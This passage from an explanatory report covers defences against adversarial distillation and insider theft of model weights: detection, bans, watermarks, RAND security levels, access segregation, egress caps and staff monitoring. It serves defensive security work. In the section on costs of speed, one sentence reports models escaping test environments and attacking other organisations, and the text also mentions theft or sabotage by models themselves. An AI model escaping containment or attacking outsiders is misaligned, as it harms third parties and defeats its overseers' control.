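The odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:1, or about a 50 per cent chance. But the signals often aren't independent. Three small companies run by one bookkeeper may share a card, an office network and a nightly schedule for legitimate reasons. Assuming independence would then make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

The developer of a model may not receive all of these signals. What it sees depends on how the customer reaches the model:

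| Route to the model | What the developer sees | Who has the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own API | Nearly everything | Nobody |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | Little or nothing | The cloud company, which sees all four kinds of signal |
| A routing service, such as OpenRouter | The prompts, with the customer's identity and network often hidden | The routing service |
| An unauthorised reseller | The prompts, mixed with those of other customers | The reseller, which profits from hiding it |

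Cloud companies are a difficult case because confidentiality is part of what they sell. Amazon's AWS promises customers that their inputs and the model's outputs are "not shared with any model providers", and a hospital may have chosen AWS for that reason. The same promise can prevent a developer from noticing a campaign against its own model, and CNAS adds that it may also limit how the cloud company uses the data internally. Cloud companies also have less reason to look for such campaigns, because they earn money from every model they host, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

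One partial solution is for the cloud company to run the detector itself. The MMD method needs only the text of the queries, so the cloud company could tell the developer only that an account had raised repeated alarms. The cloud company's contracts would have to allow this, and the two companies would need to agree on who investigates.

### Review and bans

An alarm gives a provider reason to investigate. When only one alarm in four is real, automatic bans would punish honest customers three times out of four, even if the provider knew which accounts had caused each alarm. An analyst can check whether the accounts are linked, what they ask for and whether the customer has a plausible product. The provider can then lower the accounts' rate limits or ask for proof of identity, and ban the accounts if the customer's answers aren't credible.

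Bans raise the price of copying by shortening the life of each account. A copier who wants 20,000 answers at 50 requests a day per account needs 40 accounts if each lasts ten days. At $200 per account, that costs $8,000. If the firm bans each account after two days, the copier needs 200 accounts, which cost $40,000. But if an account requires only a $2 email address, the same bans raise the cost from $80 to $400, which is too little to deter a serious competitor. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.

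Stopping an extraction campaign quickly is hard. OpenAI took about four weeks to disrupt the summer campaign against its models. A provider may also choose to wait. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and could follow it from data collection to the launch of the finished model, which helped Anthropic identify the company. An early ban would have kept MiniMax from collecting as many answers, but Anthropic would have learned less about MiniMax.

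OpenAI now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 日本時事新聞, and the number rose sharply over the summer. The company looks for links between accounts and closes whole networks together. That makes sense against a copier who replaces each lost account with another, but an innocent customer can lose their account because of one mistaken link. 新智元 compares the practice to collective punishment.

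OpenAI has not published a false-positive rate for these bans. If it closed 20,000 accounts in a week and 1 per cent of the closures were mistakes, 200 customers would wrongly lose their accounts.

Complaints give some idea of how this can affect customers, but not of how often it happens. In *Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the developer of a chat app reports losing API access for "distillation", along with a personal ChatGPT account containing hundreds of chats. The developer had appealed four days earlier and received no answer. On 8 November 2026, many users complained of sudden closures, and 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reports that they included subscribers who paid $200 a month. According to 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), many of the accounts had been shared or used to resell access, but some users said they had done neither. The article treats a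 connection with distillation as speculation. It also describes a security researcher whose account OpenAI had restored, with an apology, 11 days after closing it.

A smaller provider can avoid some of this harm by giving a reason for each ban, letting customers download their data and having someone who did not make the decision review appeals. Successful appeals would also give it a rough lower limit on how often it bans customers by mistake.

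### Sharing what a provider learns

A copier who sends 2,000 requests a day can divide them among four providers so that each sees only 500. Companies have begun to share information with one another. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave information about the July campaign to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, because other companies' models had the same weakness.

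Two areas of American law hinder information sharing between providers. Rivals worry that exchanging information could violate competition law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers' messages and records. The Act lets a provider make disclosures to protect its own rights and property, but it is unsettled whether this exception covers sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share signals that do not reveal the content of messages. The two agencies issued a similar statement for cybersecurity threats in 2014.

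CNAS also proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Technology companies already use one to recognise terrorist material. If two providers recorded the same hash, they would know they had received the same prompt, without having to share it. But an ordinary hash changes completely when a single word changes, and Anthropic saw thousands of variations on each prompt. The database would therefore need hashes that are similar for similar texts, and these could reveal more about honest customers' prompts.

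### Evidence after the copy exists

If monitoring fails, a provider may still want to show that a competitor trained on its answers. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider adds to a model's text for this purpose. In the best-known design, which Kirchenbauer and others proposed in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part before each new token. The server slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text and calculate

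$$z=\frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $g$ the number of green ones and $\gamma$ the green share of the vocabulary.

With half the vocabulary green, 1,000 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 500 green ones. If a competitor's model produces 540, $z$ is 2.5, and a value that high would occur by chance about once in 175 tests. If the same proportion holds over 10,000 tokens, $z$ rises to 8, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The provider can usually collect that much text by using the competitor's product as an ordinary customer.

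Watermarking works only if the student model learns the watermark in training. In 2024, Gu and others showed that students can learn to produce watermarked text but lose this ability with further training on ordinary text. The same year, Sander and others detected training on watermarked text when it made up as little as 5 per cent of the training data, a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. In 2025, Pan and others tested ways for a copier to remove the watermark and found that it could disappear completely while the student kept what it had learned. A watermark is therefore more likely to expose a careless copier than a well-funded laboratory that expects one. It also has no effect when the hosted model only grades the student's answers.

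A positive result doesn't prove who collected the answers. Customers publish model output on the web, and DeepSeek says its base model trained on web pages that contained such text. The provider could strengthen its case by using a different key for a group of suspicious accounts. If the competitor's model then showed that group's pattern, public web pages would be a much less likely source.

A fingerprint identifies a particular model, which makes it more useful against stolen weights. Xu and others showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to give a secret answer to a secret prompt, and that this response can survive fine-tuning. If the example firm sent its secret prompt to someone else's product and got the secret answer, it would have strong evidence that the product runs on its weights or a modified version of them. A distilled copy would normally lack the fingerprint, since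 a copier has no reason to send the secret prompt. A distilled copy would also lack the natural signature that Finlayson and colleagues found in a model's logits, because it has its own last layer.

### Government measures and the case for narrow rules

A provider can close accounts, but it has little power over a foreign company that opens new ones. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American policy institute IAPS, concludes that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, and argues for targeted government action. The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 (NSTM-4) promised that the government would help companies defend themselves and would seek to hold foreign copiers to account. The joint advisory that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published in September is one result that companies can use.

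Congress has moved more slowly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would direct the government to identify, punish and deter those who extract American models' capabilities without permission. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it still had to pass the full House and the Senate before it could go to the president. CNAS still described it as proposed legislation in June. 日本時事新聞 reports that in November OpenAI declared its support for legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract models' capabilities, which suggests that no such law was in force by then.

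The Department of Commerce can restrict exports to a foreign company by adding it to the Entity List, but the department does not currently treat API answers as controlled exports. A listed company might therefore still be able to buy access to an American model legally. CNAS recommends that the president use emergency economic powers to forbid American companies from serving designated copiers, and impose full financial sanctions if the copying continues.

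The main objection to such measures is that broad rules would restrict legitimate distillation, which is common among American developers too. From the outside, much of it looks like the behaviour that detectors search for. A university group that tests a model on 50,000 similar questions could easily set off an alarm, and a provider that faced penalties for serving a customer who copied its model would have good reason to turn the group away.

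CNAS tries to meet the objection with a narrow definition that covers only unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or an entity under its control. OpenAI defines adversarial distillation more broadly, as systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another, whoever does it. The difference would matter a great deal in a law, because providers decide in their terms of service what is authorised. OpenAI's terms now forbid customers from using its models even to grade answers for a competing model. If a law punished all "unauthorised" distillation, a company could turn a rival's ordinary research into an offence by editing its own terms. A law that targets false identities, stolen credentials and evasion of bans would cover most of what the accused companies are said to have done, and would not affect a university using a verified account.

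## Separating staff access and monitoring its use

Access segregation means dividing systems and permissions so that no one can reach more than their work requires. It is the main defence against employees who can open the storage behind a hosted model, since rate limits and traffic monitoring do not stop them.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known guide to this work is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to an armed break-in, and includes model extraction and distillation. Five work through people: bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job, pressuring the organisation, and using access the organisation has approved. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, a firm that installs every software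 update immediately can still lose its weights to a bribed administrator.

RAND then defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers | Effort RAND assumes | Examples of what the level adds for staff access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A few roles with the lowest necessary permissions; a record of who opened the weights |
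| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but far more access | No permanent access; approval by a second person; screening every six months |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output; occasional integrity tests for employees |
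| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone; an isolated network for weights not in production |

RAND's security levels first address insiders at level 3. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at level 2, so a firm can meet every requirement of that level and still be badly exposed to its own staff.

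Meeting level 3 in full would cost the example firm far more than its expected losses. RAND asks for a security team of at least 24 people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger. At $200,000 a year each, 24 people would cost $4.8 million, about 12 times the firm's expected annual loss from copying, insider leaks and weight theft combined. The firm would do better with the cheaper level 3 measures, many of which require changing permissions rather than hiring people.

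The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. In 2024, RAND considered level 5, the highest, impossible to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) addresses that level and cites US government rules for secret facilities and shielded rooms.

RAND's own successor, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published on 20 July 2026, applies the five levels to know-how. It lists 44 ways to steal know-how, including six new ones, such as learning secrets from former employees or drawing them out in conversation. Since a valuable idea can leave the company in a short conversation, it relies mainly on compartments, which keep most employees from learning the whole of a secret. At level 2, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. Level 3 adds formal compartments enforced by software, and level 4 separates them with encryption.

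### Finding out who can reach what

A firm cannot restrict access it doesn't know about, so it should start with an inventory. For each store of weights, data or code, the inventory lists every employee, outside worker, automated process and AI agent that can open it, and every copy. RAND advises searching the network regularly for copies of the weights, because a forgotten one on an ordinary server can make the protection of the main copy useless. The example firm might find this:

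| Store | People who can open it | People whose work requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and their backups | 31 | 9 |
| Training data | 64 | 16 |
| Customer logs | 42, including 30 outside support workers | 20 |
| Code and system instructions | 180 | 90 |

The next step is least privilege, which means giving each person only the permissions their work requires. Permissions tend to accumulate when people change roles. For example, an engineer who moves from training models to billing gains new permissions, and nobody removes the old ones. The firm should therefore repeat the inventory, perhaps every three months.

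If the chance of a leak is proportional to the number of people who can read the logs, cutting that number from 42 to 20 lowers the chance from 2 per cent a year to just under 1 per cent. The real reduction is probably smaller, since people who never open the logs seem less likely to steal them. But an intruder who got hold of their passwords could still use their permissions, and removing those permissions takes little effort.

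### Time limits and a second person's approval

Twenty people with permanent access to the logs can open them at any hour, which adds up to 3,360 person-hours of access a week. With time-limited access, a support worker requests permission when a case needs it, and the permission expires automatically. If each of the 20 handles five cases a week, with one hour of access per case, the total falls to 100 person-hours. The scope of each permission matters even more, because a worker whose permission covers only the customer in question can read about 1,100 exchanges instead of 45 million.

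Time limits do less against someone who wants one particular customer's conversations, as a bribed worker often will, because that worker needs only one plausible case. The firm can make this harder by unlocking a customer's conversations only after that customer asks for help, with a separate procedure for the few employees who investigate abuse.

Under second-person approval, the system grants a person access only after someone else agrees, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Carelessness is the more likely problem at the example firm, where the 20 log readers would make 5,200 requests a year. Most people will stop reading requests closely after approving thousands of honest ones. The firm should therefore require a second person's approval only for rare and dangerous actions, such as copying the weights, exporting logs in bulk or changing someone's permissions. If such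 requests come twice a week, the approver has time to ask the reason for each one.

RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights, and that at least two approve any change to sensitive code. At level 4, it also recommends waiting at least 24 hours before changing the code that controls access to the weights. Without this delay, an attacker who controlled two employees' computers could propose and approve a change overnight.

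RAND insists that nobody should be able to bypass the second approval on security-relevant code. A firm may find that hard to accept when its service fails overnight. A compromise is an emergency account that alerts the whole security team when anyone uses it and records every action for review the next day. Someone could still use the account to steal, but it would be much harder to do so secretly.

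### Separate stores and shorter retention

The firm should keep its weights, training data and customer logs in separate stores, each with its own administrators and encryption keys. If the same administrators run all the stores, any one of them can still take everything. A backup that gathers all the data in one place creates the same problem.

Internal AI tools can also undo the separation of staff access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools may show people information they have no permission to see. A company search tool should therefore use the permissions of the person asking, not broader permissions of its own.

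For weights, RAND wants even authorised employees to work without being able to copy the file freely. It suggests three arrangements:

- Employees use the model through software that the security team has checked, which returns answers or training results but never the weights.
- Researchers run any code they like on a protected server that releases only a small amount of output.
- Engineers read the weights freely on an isolated network, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

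RAND suggests letting at most 100 people use the protected server, 50 use the isolated network and 20 make copies. These figures suit a large developer better than the example firm, where 100 people would be a quarter of the staff. The arrangements also interfere with research, because much existing software for debugging models or studying how they work needs full access to the weights.

Confidential computing could protect weights from the administrators of the machines that run the model. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, which runs only code that the firm has approved. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, though in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for production on AI chips. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among areas for further work.

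Keeping logs for 7 days instead of 30 would cut the stored exchanges from 45 million to 10.5 million, leaving less for an insider to find on any given day. But it would also make copiers harder to catch. OpenAI needed about four weeks to disrupt the summer campaign against its models, and an average account at the example firm takes 40 days to send the 1,500 queries that fill one detection window. The firm could delete the full text after a week and keep only what the detector needs, such as embeddings and request counts, in a store that support staff cannot open. This store also needs protection, because embeddings can reveal some of the original text.

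### When people leave

Suppose 60 of the firm's 400 employees leave each year, and their accounts stay open for five days on average. At any moment, an average of about 0.8 former employees can then still log in. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit the risks that former employees create. They rated exposed passwords and badly configured systems the same way. Formal exit procedures appear in the framework at level 2, well before most other measures against insiders.

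When someone leaves, the firm should close their accounts within the hour, cancel any API keys they created, change shared passwords and stop any AI agents running under their name. The firm may not learn that an outside support worker has left until that worker's employer reports it. Permissions that expire every day reduce this problem because nobody has to cancel them.

Someone who plans to take files to a new job can copy them before resigning, so the firm should also check what departing employees downloaded in their last few weeks. The firm can't erase what they remember, and a nondisclosure agreement helps in court only if the firm finds out that they broke it.

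### What an egress cap protects

With an egress cap of $R$ bits per second, sending a file of $S$ bytes out of the network takes at least

$$t=\frac{8S}{R}$$

seconds. At a cap of 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s), the example firm's assets would take this long to leave:

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits per parameter | 140 GB | 13 days |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 35 GB | 3.2 days |
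| Customer text | 5 GB | 11 hours |
| The 50,000 expert examples | 200 MB | 27 minutes |
| One customer's exchanges for a month | 4.4 MB | 35 seconds |

The security team has a fair chance of noticing a constant stream of data over 13 days, but an 11-hour transfer could run overnight. At about 4 kB per exchange, 5 GB holds 1.25 million exchanges, or a month's traffic from about 1,100 accounts. Ordinary text also compresses well. If compression reduced it to a quarter of its size, the transfer would take less than three hours.

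The firm cannot solve this by lowering the cap for its whole network. Making a 5 GB transfer take 13 days would require a cap of about 0.036 Mbit/s. If the average answer is 2 kB, the firm sends its customers 3 GB of answers a day, which requires 0.28 Mbit/s on average and 0.83 Mbit/s if all the requests arrive within eight working hours. Even the 1 Mbit/s cap could delay answers at the end of the month, when accountants are busiest.

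A separate log store can have a much tighter network cap because it doesn't send answers to customers. The 20 log readers, each handling five cases a week, need about 90 MB per working day. If the firm limits the log store to 200 MB a day, stealing 5 GB would take 25 days, while a support worker could still open one customer's exchanges immediately. The cap would not protect a particular customer whose conversations someone had paid to obtain, and no network cap stops a person from photographing a screen or copying files to a portable drive.

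RAND's suggested output limits protect large models much better than small ones. One option for level 3 is a server that releases at most 400 kB an hour. (RAND describes this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 110 bytes, or 890 bits, per second.) In a year the server could release 3.5 GB, which is 0.35 per cent of a one-terabyte model but 10 per cent of the example firm's model, which takes up 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter. RAND also suggests giving up to 50 researchers a quota of 1 GB a month each. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take the firm's whole model in three weeks. RAND warns that output limits may stop being practical if much smaller models become dangerous.

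At level 4, RAND proposes a hardware limit on everything that leaves the protected machines, set at perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For the example firm, that would be 7 GB a year, which its answers to customers would use up in less than two and a half days. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and easy to fit into normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Such a limit is much better suited to a huge model used by a few researchers than to a small one with 40,000 customers.

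*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's output for signs that someone is using it to smuggle out the weights. Its stated aim is to make covert theft take days or years rather than minutes or hours. If the method works on commercial systems, a provider could protect its weights without limiting how much text it sells.

### Monitoring staff

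Even with these controls, some people must be able to open sensitive data, so firms also monitor how those people use their access. Monitoring software typically learns each person's normal activity and raises an alarm when it changes, for example when an engineer starts downloading files at night.

Suppose the example firm monitors all 400 employees with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent a month. The number of false alarms a year is

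$$400\times0.01\times12=48$$

Suppose also that one employee per decade steals customer data, training data, code or something else, and that the software catches 90 per cent of thieves. In ten years, the firm would investigate 480 false alarms and catch 0.9 thieves on average, or 533 false alarms for each thief caught. At half a day each, 48 investigations a year take about five weeks of one person's time. That workload is manageable, but an investigator who has seen hundreds of innocent explanations in a row may well accept the next one too quickly.

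Narrower alarms work much better. The table compares four kinds, with invented but plausible figures for the last three:

| What raises the alarm | False alarms in ten years | Chance of catching the thief | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour by any of the 400 employees | 480 | 90% | 533 |
| Unusual behaviour by the 45 people who need the weights, training data or logs | 54 | 72% | 75 |
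| Bulk reads of customer logs | 10 | 40% | 25 |
| Opening a decoy file | 2 | 20% | 10 |

Bulk reads are a clear warning sign only if ordinary work never requires them. When 42 people can search all the logs, one of them may have a good reason to open 200 accounts in a morning. Once support workers open one customer's account at a time, about five a week, anyone who opens 20 in a day stands out. Separating access therefore makes monitoring more accurate and limits the damage. An alert for bulk reads would still miss someone who took one customer's exchanges each week.

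A decoy file looks valuable but has no legitimate use, so almost anyone who opens it is either curious or dishonest. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, though it reports that many experts think such decoys are ineffective. They are probably better at catching intruders, who have to search, than insiders who already know where the real files are. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a related method, the canary trap, at level 4. The firm deliberately gives different people different false details. If one of these details turns up at a competitor, the firm knows where to start looking, although the information has already leaked by then.

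Colleagues may notice warning signs that software cannot. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes before the arrest. That supports training staff to report concerns, but the figure covers only convicted employees, so we cannot use it to estimate how many innocent employees also seemed worried, angry or short of money.

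### What leading developers promise

Anthropic has announced several of these controls for its most capable models. In May 2025, it said that access to weights required approval by two people, that employees' computers could run only approved software, and that it had begun to use egress caps. But in its February 2026 risk report, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes, Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from its current security standard because stopping them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

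This exception may be common. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyses a model laboratory with egress caps on employees' devices, short sessions for privileged accounts and approval by several people for especially sensitive assets. That laboratory aims to resist unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated ones or states. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, calls for safeguards that are robust to malicious people inside and outside the company. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's levels for its security recommendations.

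It is better for a company to state such an exception than to promise protection it can't provide, but the scope of the exception depends on what "sophisticated" means. An employee working with a foreign intelligence service clearly qualifies. A disgruntled engineer with years of experience and permission to work on the weights could do just as much damage without outside help. An assessor should ask the developer which skills, permissions and outside support put someone beyond its defences, and how many current employees fit that description.

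The law adds little detail. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to follow their own plans. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. These rules mainly address severe harm from powerful models, so a customer worried about a support worker reading its invoices has to rely on privacy law and its contract.

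*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends access counts that also cover retired models and versions with fewer safeguards. Developers would give these counts to regulators in confidence, since a malicious insider could use the details as a guide. The drawback is that customers and outside researchers could not check them.

### OpenAI's shared repository and other developers' changes

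OpenAI keeps most of its code in one repository. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that such a repository makes it easier to work across projects but separates them less well than individual repositories would. AI coding agents increase the risk because they can have broad, permanent access.

In 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security start-up, started from a flaw in OpenAI's public forum and took less than 72 hours to get into employees' accounts and from there into the internal repository. They submitted one harmless proposed change and stopped without reading the source code. Although they were outsiders, the employees' permissions determined how far they could go. Plumb's article stresses the difference between what an agent can read and what it can change, and an insider who wants to copy code needs only permission to read it.

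OpenAI has since put more people on security. AsiaOne reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, took charge of securing its internal systems and in August moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to this work. The figure comes from one unnamed person. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and it says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. On 2 November it announced a "security sprint" with researchers from Cathedral Systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). None of these reports says how many people could open the shared repository before and after the changes, which would be the clearest measure of progress.

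Other developers are also vetting people and separating their offices, according to Constantin's summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence services to watch for risks among its own staff, and says it vets employees strictly. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. OpenAI has put turnstiles and closed-off areas in its offices and separated public meeting rooms from private ones. These physical barriers protect conversations and whiteboards, which permission systems do not cover.

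### Costs in speed, trust and fairness

Security measures take time away from other work. If support workers at the example firm wait ten minutes for each of their 100 weekly log-access requests, they lose about 17 hours a week, nearly half of one full-time job. Automatic checks could reduce most of these waits to seconds. Access restrictions can slow researchers at a large developer even more, because they often need to combine ideas and code from several projects.

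Competition makes these delays harder to accept. Will DePue, who left OpenAI's research staff in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", AsiaOne reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives to warn them about security during model tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. The warnings were not about staff theft, but a company that sets aside one kind of security to meet a release date will probably treat protection against staff theft the same way.

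Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about whether the protection was worth the burden than about the facts. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strict measures were burdensome. Some of the strictest measures would change employees' private lives. Level 4 includes limits on international travel, a duty to report relationships and reviews of social media use, and level 5 includes on-site living quarters.

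Monitoring can also damage trust. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent a month, an employee who stays at the example firm for four years has a 38 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm, and will come under suspicion if managers hear about it. The firm can reduce the harm by having someone outside the employee's department review alarms, and by deleting false ones. It should also tell staff what it monitors, which RAND recommends as a deterrent.

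People who report problems need particular protection. Monitoring software can mistake an employee who collects documents to show a regulator for a thief. If staff fear that raising concerns will attract attention, a firm may lose its best source of information about its own weaknesses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include protection for whistleblowers at level 2, before they recommend any software that analyses employees' behaviour.

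Foreign nationals may bear more of these burdens than their colleagues, because much of the concern is about spying by other states. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that 100 of the example firm's 400 employees are foreign nationals and that they are five times as likely as the others to steal. With one thief per decade, a ban on foreign nationals would on average exclude more than 99 honest people and leave 38 per cent of the risk, which comes from the other 300 employees. Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of US military intelligence, two spies whom RAND cites, were American citizens.

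U.S. employment law forbids discrimination by national origin and, in many cases, by citizenship. But U.S. export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, so a company sometimes has to ask about nationality before it grants access.

A firm can avoid much of the unfairness by basing its controls on each person's job. Everyone who can copy the weights would go through the same screening, and everyone who reads logs would have the same time limits. Personal circumstances still matter. A government can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, and strict travel rules are hardest on people with family abroad. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a confidential channel for employees who think someone is targeting them. The channel will work only if employees can use it without losing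 their access or their job.
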